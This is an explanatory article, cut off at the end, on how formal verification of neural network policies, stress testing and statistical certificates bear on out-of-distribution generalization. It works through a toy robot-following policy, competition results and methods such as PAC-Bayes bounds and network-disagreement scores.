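# Formal verification results as evidence about out-of-distribution generalization

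## What a verifier proves and what "out of distribution" means

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in a stated set. It grew out of formal verification, the older practice of proving that a program or a chip meets its specification. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a rule, then proves that the network obeys the rule throughout the set, returns an input that breaks the rule, or stops without an answer.

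Much of the interest in verifiers comes from their use on learned policies. A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a system's observations to its actions and that engineers train instead of writing by hand. Engineers can test a policy in conditions like those of its training, but they also want to know what it will do in conditions that training left out. A proof that covers infinitely many inputs looks like evidence about this. How good the evidence is depends on which inputs the proof covers and which inputs the system will encounter, and the two are easy to confuse.

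### Distributions and input domains

Suppose a small robot follows another robot down a warehouse aisle. It measures the gap x to the leader in metres, and its policy outputs a forward speed in metres per second. During training the gap was always between 0 and 1 metres, and some gaps were more common than others. The training distribution is those gaps together with their probabilities. An input domain is a set of inputs without probabilities, such as all gaps from 0 to 2 metres. Training depends on the distribution, because common gaps affect the network's weights more often than rare ones. A verifier works on the domain, so how often a gap occurs doesn't affect its result.

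*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as out of distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs from the one in training. This broad definition includes shifts in which every input is familiar. If the frequencies of the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same, the survey calls this covariate shift.

People use "out of distribution" loosely for at least three situations, and the robot can meet all of them:

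- **A rare input inside the training range.** A gap of two centimetres did occur in training, but once in a hundred thousand measurements. The distribution has not changed, so strictly speaking nothing here is out of distribution. Training just gave the network little reason to get this case right.
- **Familiar inputs in new proportions.** The aisle fills up, and nearly all gaps are now under ten centimetres. Every one of them occurred in training, but the distribution is new.
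- **An input outside the range.** The leader drives off and the gap grows to 2.5 metres, which never happened in training.

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists mismatched distributions and under-represented corner cases as separate reasons why networks fail on new inputs. It also lists overfitting, where the network has fitted the quirks of its training data.

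Inputs outside the range are the hardest case in principle. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) frames the problem in terms of the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that could have occurred. The correct answer outside the support can be anything, so even with more data from inside it, the problem has no definite solution unless someone assumes how the inside and outside are related.

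When a policy has several inputs, a domain that looks like the training range can contain many inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Engineers usually write an input domain as a range for each variable, which makes a box. Suppose the robot also measures its own speed, and in training it was always slow when the gap was short. The box still contains the pair "short gap, top speed" because each value lies inside its own range, even though training never produced the two together.

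For policies, the shift is often in the environment that produces the inputs rather than in a single input. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards as it acts in an environment. The survey describes an environment by its context, which is whatever stays fixed during one run and determines how the environment starts and responds, such as the level of a game, the patient in a medical task or the road surface. In Procgen, a suite of computer games, researchers train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution of levels. For the warehouse robot, the leader's speed is a context because it stays fixed during a run and affects which gaps occur, although it is not one of the policy's inputs.

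### The query and its two answers

Amir and colleagues define a verification query as a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The verifier checks whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q is the negation of the wanted behaviour, so any such input is a counterexample. If the answer is SAT ("satisfiable"), the verifier returns a concrete counterexample. UNSAT is the desired answer and means that no counterexample exists. This proves the specification, which states that the output has the wanted property for every input that meets P.

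Let the robot's policy be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2),

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most verification work concerns networks with ReLUs, and this is a very small one. The robot has no sensor at the back, so the rule is that it must never reverse: f(x) ≥ 0. Two cases cover all gaps.

- For x between 0 and 1, the quantity 2x − 2 is at most 0, the second term vanishes, and f(x) = x.
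- For x above 1, both terms are positive, and f(x) = x − (2x − 2) = 2 − x.

On the training range, the policy sensibly slows the robot as the leader gets closer. Beyond one metre, the robot's speed falls as the gap widens, reaches zero at two metres and then turns negative. Given the domain [0, 2] and the output condition f(x) < 0, a verifier returns UNSAT, which proves the rule on that domain. On [0, 3] it returns SAT with a counterexample such as x = 2.5, where f(x) = −0.5 and the robot reverses at half a metre per second.

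The second ReLU outputs zero for every gap in the training range, so no test on [0, 1] could distinguish this network from one consisting of ReLU(x) alone, which would obey the rule everywhere. The proof on [0, 2] is correct, but it covers only reversing. At a gap of 1.9 metres, the robot moves at just 0.1 metres per second with clear floor ahead, which is bad driving but doesn't violate the specification.

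A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if it settles every question it accepts, given enough time. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete, so some of their runs end in "unknown". The developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, claim both properties in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They say that its bounds always enclose the true outputs and that it eventually reaches a verdict on ReLU networks. Reaching that verdict can take a long time.

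Soundness also depends on exactly what the query means. Until 2026, people writing queries in the standard language, VNN-LIB, could not state whether they meant exact real numbers or a computer's rounded arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) added number types to the language for this reason. The old version also assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two networks into a single file to compare them.

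### How solvers work, and why the problem is hard

Constraint solving treats the network as a list of equations and inequalities. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and each is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Once the solver has picked a case for every ReLU, the network is linear, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can determine whether any input meets all the conditions. For f on [0, 3], the choice "both active" requires x ≥ 1 and the query requires 2 − x < 0, so any x above 2 satisfies both. On [0, 2], every choice leads to a contradiction, and together the contradictions prove that no input satisfies the query. Practical solvers avoid trying every choice. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers that extracts from each contradiction a rule for skipping other choices that would fail in the same way.

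Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper limits on the outputs. The simplest version uses intervals. For x in [0, 2], ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and so does ReLU(2x − 2), so their difference lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the domain into pieces and bounds each one. The limits are 0 and 1 on [0, 1], and 0 and 1.5 on [1, 1.5], which proves the rule on both pieces. On [1.5, 2] they are −0.5 and 1, which neither proves nor refutes the rule. Further halving always leaves a small unproved piece next to x = 2, where f is exactly zero.

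The leading tools fix this with tighter bounds, carrying linear functions of the input through the network instead of constants. Over the domain [0, 2], the line x lies on or above ReLU(2x − 2), so f(x) ≥ x − x = 0, which completes the proof without splitting the domain. This is a simple example of the approach used by the verifier α,β-CROWN, which computes such bounds on graphics processors and adds branch and bound over the inputs or over the active and inactive cases of individual ReLUs.

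A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and probably no method can avoid this exponential growth in general. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that the verification question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, repairing flaws in the proof that researchers had relied on since 2017. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly.

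The proof has two halves. For the checking half, it is enough to guess each ReLU's case correctly, because a single linear program can then complete the check. The older proof guessed the input itself, without showing that a suitable input could be written down in reasonable space. The hardness half translates a classic problem called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. In the network, inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. The example clause becomes 1 − ReLU(b − a − c), which equals 0 when A is false, B is true and C is false, and equals 1 otherwise. The network adds up all the clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal their number. An input like 0.4 would break the translation, so each input also feeds a small gadget, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which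 equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3SAT problem.

Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty remains even with one hidden layer and one output. It disappears if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit. However, this difficulty is a worst-case result. VNN-COMP 2026, the yearly competition for these tools, included 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools settled every one of them.

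### One decision or a whole run

Everything so far concerns one pass through the network. "For every gap in [0, 2], the commanded speed is not negative" is an open-loop property, which covers a single decision and not what happens next. "Starting from any gap in [0, 2], the robot never reverses" is a closed-loop property, which covers the policy and its environment acting on each other over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the two kinds step-wise and multi-step. Its central point is that a policy affects which states it meets, so small errors can compound even when every decision passes its check.

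The robot shows how much the two can differ. A closed-loop proof needs an environment model, the equations or simulator that stand in for the real world. Here the model is that the gap grows at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus f(x). We assume the leader drives at a steady 0.5 metres per second.

From a starting gap of 1.8 metres, the follower drives at only 0.2 metres per second, so the gap widens and the follower slows further, then reverses once the gap passes two metres. From any starting gap under 1.5 metres, it settles half a metre behind the leader and never reverses. If the leader drives faster than 1 metre per second, the most the policy commands, the follower ends up reversing from every starting gap. The network is the same in all these cases, and the open-loop proof on [0, 2] remains valid. Someone who hears "proved safe up to two metres" and expects the robot not to back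 up has received false reassurance, which is a valid or apparent proof that leads people to expect safe behaviour that does not follow from it.

Closed-loop proofs are harder because the verifier has to push a whole set of states through the policy and the model repeatedly, and the slack in each round of bounds carries into the next. Marzari and colleagues report that this excess grows with the number of steps. One way to avoid this is to use a certificate, a function of the state with a property that can be checked one step at a time. A Lyapunov function, for example, measures something like distance from the goal. If it falls at every step from every state in a region that the system cannot leave, the system must approach the goal, so checking single steps proves a claim about endless runs. The claim still holds only for the environment model.

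### Stress testing

The main alternative to proof is stress testing, which means running a system under hard conditions and recording the failures. Engineers can pick the conditions by hand, draw them at random, or search for them with an optimiser. A failure found this way is as strong evidence as a verifier's counterexample, but a clean record is weaker evidence than a proof, at least on the same domain and for the same system. Suppose someone tests the policy f on [0, 2.001] with a thousand random gaps. Only about one gap in two thousand breaks the rule, so all thousand tests pass with a probability of about 61 percent, while a verifier finds the violation at once. However, a tester can put the actual robot in an actual aisle, and the result then doesn't depend on a model of the environment.

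The two methods overlap in practice. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if they find none. SobolBox, a competition entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, only searches, and reports UNSAT when the worst outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

### What tools could settle in 2026

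VNN-COMP gives a reasonable picture of the state of the tools. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, up from 25 benchmarks the year before. Ladner and colleagues count 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Each instance combines one network, one specification and a time limit, which is typically between twenty seconds and a few minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track and all 245 in the extended track, or 94 percent overall. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect or unsupported answer.

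The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier from the 2010s. They included fully connected and convolutional networks, image generators, a cut-down object detector and small transformers. All are far smaller than the large language models behind chatbots, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels. It could not settle 22 of 60 instances on a set of image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. The benchmark's author had picked many of those 60 because the same tool had been slow or had failed on them. No tool proved any of the 45 instances about traffic signs, and the winner found counterexamples for 36.

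The results also allow a rough comparison of proof with search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, follows the network's gradient to look for counterexamples, then makes one modest attempt at a proof. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. So a simple search could find most of the violations in these benchmarks, and more complex methods helped mainly with proofs. The exception is a benchmark whose builders hid counterexamples from gradient search on purpose, where SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

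Seven benchmarks with 488 instances, 13 percent of the total, deal with policies or control, though for three of them this is inferred from their names. Part of an eighth deals with networks that choose the quality of streamed video. Two more deal with realistic changes to images, the kind of shift that worries engineers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on all of these except the video networks.

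| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advice for aircraft on a collision course | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Two variants of ACAS Xu | 100 | 46 | 54 |
| LinearizeNN: steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Cersyve: safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 |
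| Dist Shift: sheared images of handwritten digits | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| MetaRoom: object recognition from a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 |

Most of the other benchmarks concern certified robustness, a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same everywhere within a stated set around one input. The set usually consists of tiny changes to an image's pixels. The largest benchmark, with 1,080 instances, applies a similar test to sentences that a language model has turned into vectors. A few benchmarks are synthetic tests of the verifiers themselves.

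Only two of the described benchmarks, Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, explicitly include closed-loop questions, with a total of 92 instances. Both build the environment model into the network, so that a single pass represents one step of the loop. Cersyve's queries, unusually, cover the entire bounded state space of each task, though the tasks have only two to six state variables. LSNC-ReLU models a quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate the equations of motion in two dimensions. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the LSNC-ReLU specifications.

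The two image benchmarks are narrower than their names suggest. Dist Shift joins a digit classifier to a second network that has learned to produce sheared versions of an image. The proof covers every image the second network generates within a small region of its settings, so the only shift it covers is shearing as that network imitates it. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

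## What a proof or a counterexample implies about unseen conditions

Some conclusions about new conditions follow from logic and probability alone, without any experiment. They need a little notation. D is the input domain of a proof, P is the training distribution, and Q is the deployment distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur once the system is in use. (In the verification queries above, P and Q stood for two conditions. From here on they are distributions.)

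Since a proof over D holds whatever the frequencies of the inputs, violations can only come from outside D:

Pr_Q(violation) ≤ Q(outside D)

P does not appear in this inequality. If the aisle fills up and nearly all gaps shrink to under ten centimetres, a proof on [0, 2] still holds. If instead half a percent of the gaps in deployment exceed two metres, the policy commands reverse in at most half a percent of its decisions. The toy policy f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2) reaches this limit because f is negative at every gap above two metres. The policy ReLU(x) has the same proof on the same domain but never commands reverse, so nobody can tell from the proof alone which of the two policies they have.

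Half a percent of decisions can still affect almost every run. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 3,000 in a five-minute run, so on average it would meet 15 gaps beyond two metres. With a closed-loop proof, it is easier to count runs rather than decisions. D is then a set of starting states and environments, and Q gives the probabilities of whole runs.

### From a proved rule to harm

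People usually care about harm, and the specification only stands in for it. Suppose a closed-loop proof covers every run in D, and the robot nevertheless causes harm. Then at least one of these things happened:

- The run fell outside D.
- The environment model was wrong for that run, for example because the leader did not keep to the steady speed in the model.
- The specification permitted the harm. A robot that must never reverse may still drive forwards into a fallen pallet.
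- The proof was invalid, through a bug in the verifier or a mismatch between the verified network and the one in the robot.

If none of them happened, the robot met the specification and the specification ruled out the harm. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent. This is the union bound, and it gives

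Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(outside D) + Pr(wrong model) + Pr(harm the specification permits) + Pr(invalid proof)

With made-up but plausible figures, that might be 0.5% + 2% + 1% + 0.1% = 3.6%. This sum is an upper bound, and the true chance may be far lower because a slightly wrong model often does no damage.

A better verifier can enlarge D or prove a stricter specification, but it can't correct a wrong model, which accounts for more than half of the total here. Engineers can widen the model, for example to cover every leader speed up to one metre per second, but then the proof gets harder and the specification may turn out to be false. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists model mismatch as an open problem. It is also unsettled whether a guarantee should cover one closed-loop system or a whole set of possible environments.

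The 0.1 percent for an invalid proof is someone's degree of belief that the proof is invalid, while the other figures are frequencies. An invalid proof is invalid in every run, so the 0.1 percent can't be the share of runs with an invalid proof. The total therefore combines frequencies with a degree of belief.

### How many test runs would do as well

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure probability of an autonomous vehicle as the total probability, in actual operation, of the scenarios in which it fails. In the notation here, that is p, the probability of failure under Q. If trials from Q are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5 percent, because any larger p would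 make the clean record less likely than that. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To get 3.6 percent, n has to be about 83. So about 83 clean runs in real aisles support a limit of the same size as the proof with all its allowances, without requiring an environment model.

For modest safety targets, then, a proof may not be worth the trouble. Its advantage over testing grows when failures have to be very rare. Showing by testing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and each tenfold stricter limit takes ten times as many. The union bound doesn't require these extra runs, but all four of its terms have to be below one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that the term for the environment model is that small.

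The terms of the union bound also need evidence, and much of it has to come from deployment. By the same rule of three, showing that at most 0.5 percent of runs fall outside D takes about 600 observed runs with none outside. These observations take less work than trials because nobody has to run the policy or judge whether it did well. Logs from a robot under human control might be enough, provided the human doesn't steer it into different situations. The logs may also stay useful after engineers retrain the policy, whereas they would have to repeat the 83 trials. The rule of three assumes a constant failure probability, and Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings undermine that assumption.

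### Tests from the training distribution

Many tests come from P instead, because P is what the simulator or the dataset provides. Let A be the set of inputs on which the policy fails. Clean trials from P limit Pr_P(A), and the question is what they imply about Pr_Q(A). The link is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common an input x is in deployment than in training. If it is at most M everywhere, then

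Pr_Q(A) = ∫_A q(x) dx = ∫_A [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx ≤ M · Pr_P(A)

Suppose 2 percent of the gaps in training were under ten centimetres. In the crowded aisle, all gaps are that short, and their relative frequencies are the same as among the short gaps in training. Each short gap is therefore 50 times as common, so M = 50. After 3,000 clean trials from P, the rule of three limits the failure rate under P to 0.1 percent, and multiplying by M gives a limit of 5 percent under Q. Sixty clean trials from Q would have given the same limit, because only about 60 of the 3,000 trials from P had short gaps.

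If Q puts weight where P has none, no finite M exists. Gaps between one and two metres never occurred in training, so a million clean trials on [0, 1] are compatible with any failure rate there. The proof on [0, 2] shows that the rate of reversing there is zero. Verification's clearest advantage over testing on P is that a proof can cover inputs that training could never have produced. Neither the proof nor the tests help at 2.5 metres, which is outside the range of both.

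### What a counterexample adds

A counterexample proves that the policy breaks the rule somewhere in D, but doesn't show how often it will do so in deployment. For example, the policy breaks the never-reverse rule whenever the gap is above two metres, which is a third of the domain [0, 3]. The probability of a violation is zero if the deployment distribution is confined to [0, 2], and one if every gap in deployment is above two metres.

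Ordinary software has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults hardly improves safety, and a verifier's counterexample may well expose a fault that causes failures just as rarely.

A single counterexample sometimes shows that nearby inputs fail too. The slope of f always lies between −1 and 1. At x = 2.5 the output is −0.5, so it must also be negative at every gap less than half a metre away, which covers the range between two and three metres. For deep networks, the known bounds on the slope are usually so loose that the same argument covers only a tiny neighbourhood.

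In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) measure the size of the violating region directly, as the share of inputs in the domain that break the rule. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals so that they can be counted. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. If both are true, it halves the domain and repeats the checks on each half. On [0, 3], the half up to 1.5 is entirely safe. Splitting the other half shows that everything from 2.25 upwards is unsafe, and one more split shows that inputs from 1.5 to 1.875 are safe. The violation rate must then lie between 25 and 37.5 percent, and further splits narrow that range towards a third.

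Counting all the inputs that violate a property is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT problem, because the translation from 3SAT into a network matches each solution with exactly one violating input. In their experiments, the exact counter took three to four hours on small networks with two inputs, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

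They therefore also give a randomised method for estimating the count. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the domain so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count, then scales the count back up. Uneven cuts make the estimate less precise, but the lower limit is still valid with at least 99 percent confidence because the method slightly reduces each estimate and takes the lowest of 350 runs. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the number of violating inputs.

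The paper applies this method to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using a rule about distant, much slower aircraft that 34 of the networks break. For one network, inputs that break the rule make up between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of the domain. The paper suggests using such figures to choose the safest of several flawed networks, but that would require tighter intervals, since the ones it reports for five of these networks all overlap.

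A violation rate is the probability of a violation only if every input in the domain is equally likely, and aircraft encounters are far from equally likely. The violating region itself would be more useful than its size, because anyone with an estimate of Q could then add up the probability inside that region. Some tools compute the region approximately. In a comparison in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a small collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method, PREMAP, recovered 91 percent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

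### Certificates for every distribution near P

All the guarantees so far concern either a set of inputs or a single distribution. Some researchers prove statements about all distributions within a certain distance of P. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If a classifier's error rate under P is e, its error rate under any distribution within distance ρ is at most

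e + 2C√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), with C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²),

as long as ρ² is no larger than 1 − √e. An error rate of 1 percent becomes at most 5.7 percent at a distance of 0.1, and at most 25 percent at 0.3. To put these distances in proportion, replacing 2 percent of the inputs with entirely new ones shifts the distribution by 0.1, and replacing 17 percent shifts it by 0.3.

The method treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its results on samples from P, so it works for large image classifiers that verifiers struggle with. However, the user has to supply ρ, the distance between the training and deployment distributions, and Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem. The distance also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the two distributions share no inputs, and the certificate then allows an error rate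 of 100 percent. This happened in one of their experiments, where the low digits in the training images were green and the high digits red, and the test images had the colours swapped. The classifier had learned colour instead of shape and failed on the swapped images. For mixtures of the two kinds of image, the certificate gave fairly tight limits.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays informative even when the two do not overlap. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses it for changes in the colour, brightness and saturation of images. The classifier first alters each image by a random amount. Two similar images then produce largely the same set of altered images, and the classifier's accuracy on the two can differ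 only to the extent that these sets do not overlap. For brightness and saturation, if the random alterations range over a width a, an average shift of ε lowers accuracy by at most ε/a. A shift of a tenth of the width therefore lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

This certificate applies to the randomised classifier, not the original. It assumes that the correct answers stay the same and that the shift is of the kind the distance measures. For example, the colour distance between two images is infinite if no change of colour turns one into the other. Kumar and colleagues leave shifts such as weather to future work.

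### Guarantees from sampled environments

For policies, the best-developed approach is PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on the training cases. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar apply it to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018). They use "environment" to mean anything external to the robot, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. They assume that the N training environments and all future ones come independently from the same unknown distribution.

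Their method learns a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws its policy from that. Before seeing any data, the engineers fix a starting distribution, the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

expected failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies away from the prior. A set of policies that has adapted itself closely to a few environments pays a large penalty. (For the final figures the authors use a somewhat tighter version.)

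In simulation, a wheeled robot used a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. With 100 training environments, the method guaranteed a success rate of 82.2 percent, and the true rate, estimated from 100,000 new environments, was about 91.3 percent. A neural network that chose how to grasp objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 percent and succeeded on 82 percent of 1,000 new objects. A small drone had a guarantee of 88.6 percent from simulated training and succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. That result agrees with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because 18 out of 20 is compatible with true rates from about 68 to 99 percent. The theorem also doesn't cover the move from the simulator to the netted flight area.

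These environments are new but not out of distribution. To cover out-of-distribution environments, Majumdar and colleagues add an allowance for any deployment distribution within a stated KL divergence of the training distribution. They tested this by increasing the cylinders' average radius from 0.49 to 0.60 metres. With 5,000 training environments, the guarantee was 80.3 percent and the estimated true rate was 91.8 percent. The guarantee for an ordinary policy without any shift was 93 percent, so even this mild change lowered it by almost 13 points. They could calculate the divergence only because they had designed both distributions.

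Researchers have extended the approach in several directions. *PAC-DP* (2026), for example, uses it to train diffusion policies for robots. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the earlier work allows for shift with a constant that is the same however sharply the controller reacts to disturbances. They replace the constant with the size of the shift, measured as a Wasserstein distance, multiplied by the sensitivity of the controller's cost to disturbances. Controllers that react less sharply then get better guarantees. So far they have a practical version only for linear systems, and the user still has to supply the size of the shift.

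Conformal prediction requires no such distance, but it does require samples from deployment. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a controller that switches to a learned backup policy near danger. They start the system from states sampled from the deployment distribution and record the smallest safety margin in each run. Suppose 19 runs all stay safe. If the next run is exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the 20 carries no information, its margin is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It can be unsafe only if its margin is smaller than all the others, which has a 1 in 20 chance, so it stays safe with a probability of at least 95 percent.

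The conformal figure looks much better than the rule of three's upper limit of about 15 percent for the failure rate after 19 clean runs. Both are correct, but the conformal figure is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that might have come up. In an unlucky 5 percent of those sets, the true chance of a worse run is above 15 percent. Tabbara and colleagues point out this averaging. They also note that exchangeability can fail when the calibrated controller visits different states from the controller that collected the data, so they certify the final controller on fresh runs.

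### Proofs and tests as evidence

A proof has no logical consequences outside D, but it may still be evidence about what happens there, just as a good exam result is evidence about questions that weren't on the exam. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often policies that generalize would yield the result divided by how often policies that don't generalize would yield it. Multiplying the prior odds that the policy generalizes by this ratio gives the new odds.

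Suppose half of all policies of some type generalize to the intended conditions. A verifier proves the specification for 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, and finds counterexamples for the remaining policies in both groups. A proof triples the odds that a policy generalizes, raising the probability from 50 to 75 percent. A counterexample divides the odds by seven, lowering the probability to 12.5 percent. A policy with a counterexample can still generalize because it may violate the specification only in a part of the domain that never comes up in use, such as a short gap at top speed.

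For the warehouse robot, the good policy ReLU(x) and the bad policy f both pass on [0, 2], so a proof there is no evidence about which one the robot is running. Only ReLU(x) passes on [0, 3], so a proof there shows that the robot is running ReLU(x) rather than f. A weak specification also brings the ratio close to 1, because a network that always outputs zero also satisfies a requirement never to reverse. If engineers keep feeding counterexamples back into training until the verifier finds no more, more bad policies will pass. The proof is still valid inside D, but it is weaker evidence about behavior outside D.

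The same reasoning applies to test results. A policy that never fails is certain to complete 83 clean runs, while one that fails in 3.6 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of doing so, a likelihood ratio of about 21. The ratio is almost 1 if the alternative is a policy that fails once in a million runs. The prior also matters, and it is hard to justify in detail. Zhao and colleagues favour conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, and the calculation takes the most pessimistic result compatible with it.

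The pass rates in the example above were invented, and no one can derive the real ones from a proof. To find them, researchers have to train many policies, score each one, and then test it in new conditions. Amir and colleagues did this with a score for how much independently trained networks disagree.

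## Experiments that use disagreement between networks to predict generalization

Two networks with the same design and training data usually learn different policies, because their starting weights and the order of the data are random. The two may be hard to tell apart in familiar conditions but can act quite differently in unfamiliar ones. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used a verifier to measure these differences and predict which policies would cope with new conditions. Their experiments are among the most direct tests, if not the most direct, of whether verification can predict generalization. They covered three control tasks, and the extended 2024 paper added a fourth task and more comparisons with methods that need less computation.

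The method assumes that if independently trained policies agree on an input, they are probably right, because there are many ways to get a decision wrong but right decisions should resemble each other. This assumption is called the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. One attraction of the method is that nobody has to define good behaviour. The verifier needs only an input domain and a way to measure how far apart two outputs are.

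### From pairs of networks to a score

To compare two networks, Amir and colleagues join them into one larger network that feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. They then ask the verifier whether any input in the domain makes the outputs differ by at least some amount α. If the answer is SAT, they try a larger α, and if it is UNSAT, a smaller one. Halving the remaining range each time closes in on the largest difference anywhere in the domain, which they call the pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT):

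PDT(N₁, N₂) = the smallest α such that |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in the domain

A network's disagreement score is the average of its pairwise disagreement thresholds (PDTs) with the other networks in the pool. The method drops the quarter of the pool with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the remaining networks, and repeats this until the scores are nearly equal. The PDTs don't change, so the verifier isn't needed after the first round.

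The warehouse robot shows how this works. Suppose four training runs produced these policies, which all command a speed of x for every gap x in the training range from 0 to 1 metres:

| Policy | Speed at a gap of 3 metres | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.1x − 0.1) | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2) | −1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x − 3) | 9 | 7.4 | dropped |

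On the domain [0, 3], every pair differs most at three metres, so the PDTs are the differences between the speeds in the second column. The method first drops the policy that moves forward at nine metres per second, then f, which reverses. The two remaining policies never differ by more than 0.2 metres per second.

The outputs in the actual experiments are also single numbers, and for two of the four tasks the distance is the plain difference, as here. For the other two, Amir and colleagues find the largest difference among inputs where both policies push right (or not at all) and the largest among inputs where both push left (or not at all), then take the smaller of the two. They argue that good and bad policies may differ in the direction of a push as well as its strength. This is a strange argument for the formula, because the formula leaves out every input where the two policies push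 in opposite directions.

### Four tests

Each test began with a pool of networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Amir and colleagues discarded any network that did badly in its training conditions, so the rest would all have passed ordinary testing on the training distribution. They ran the selection on a wider input domain, then tested every network in new conditions from that domain to see which had generalized.

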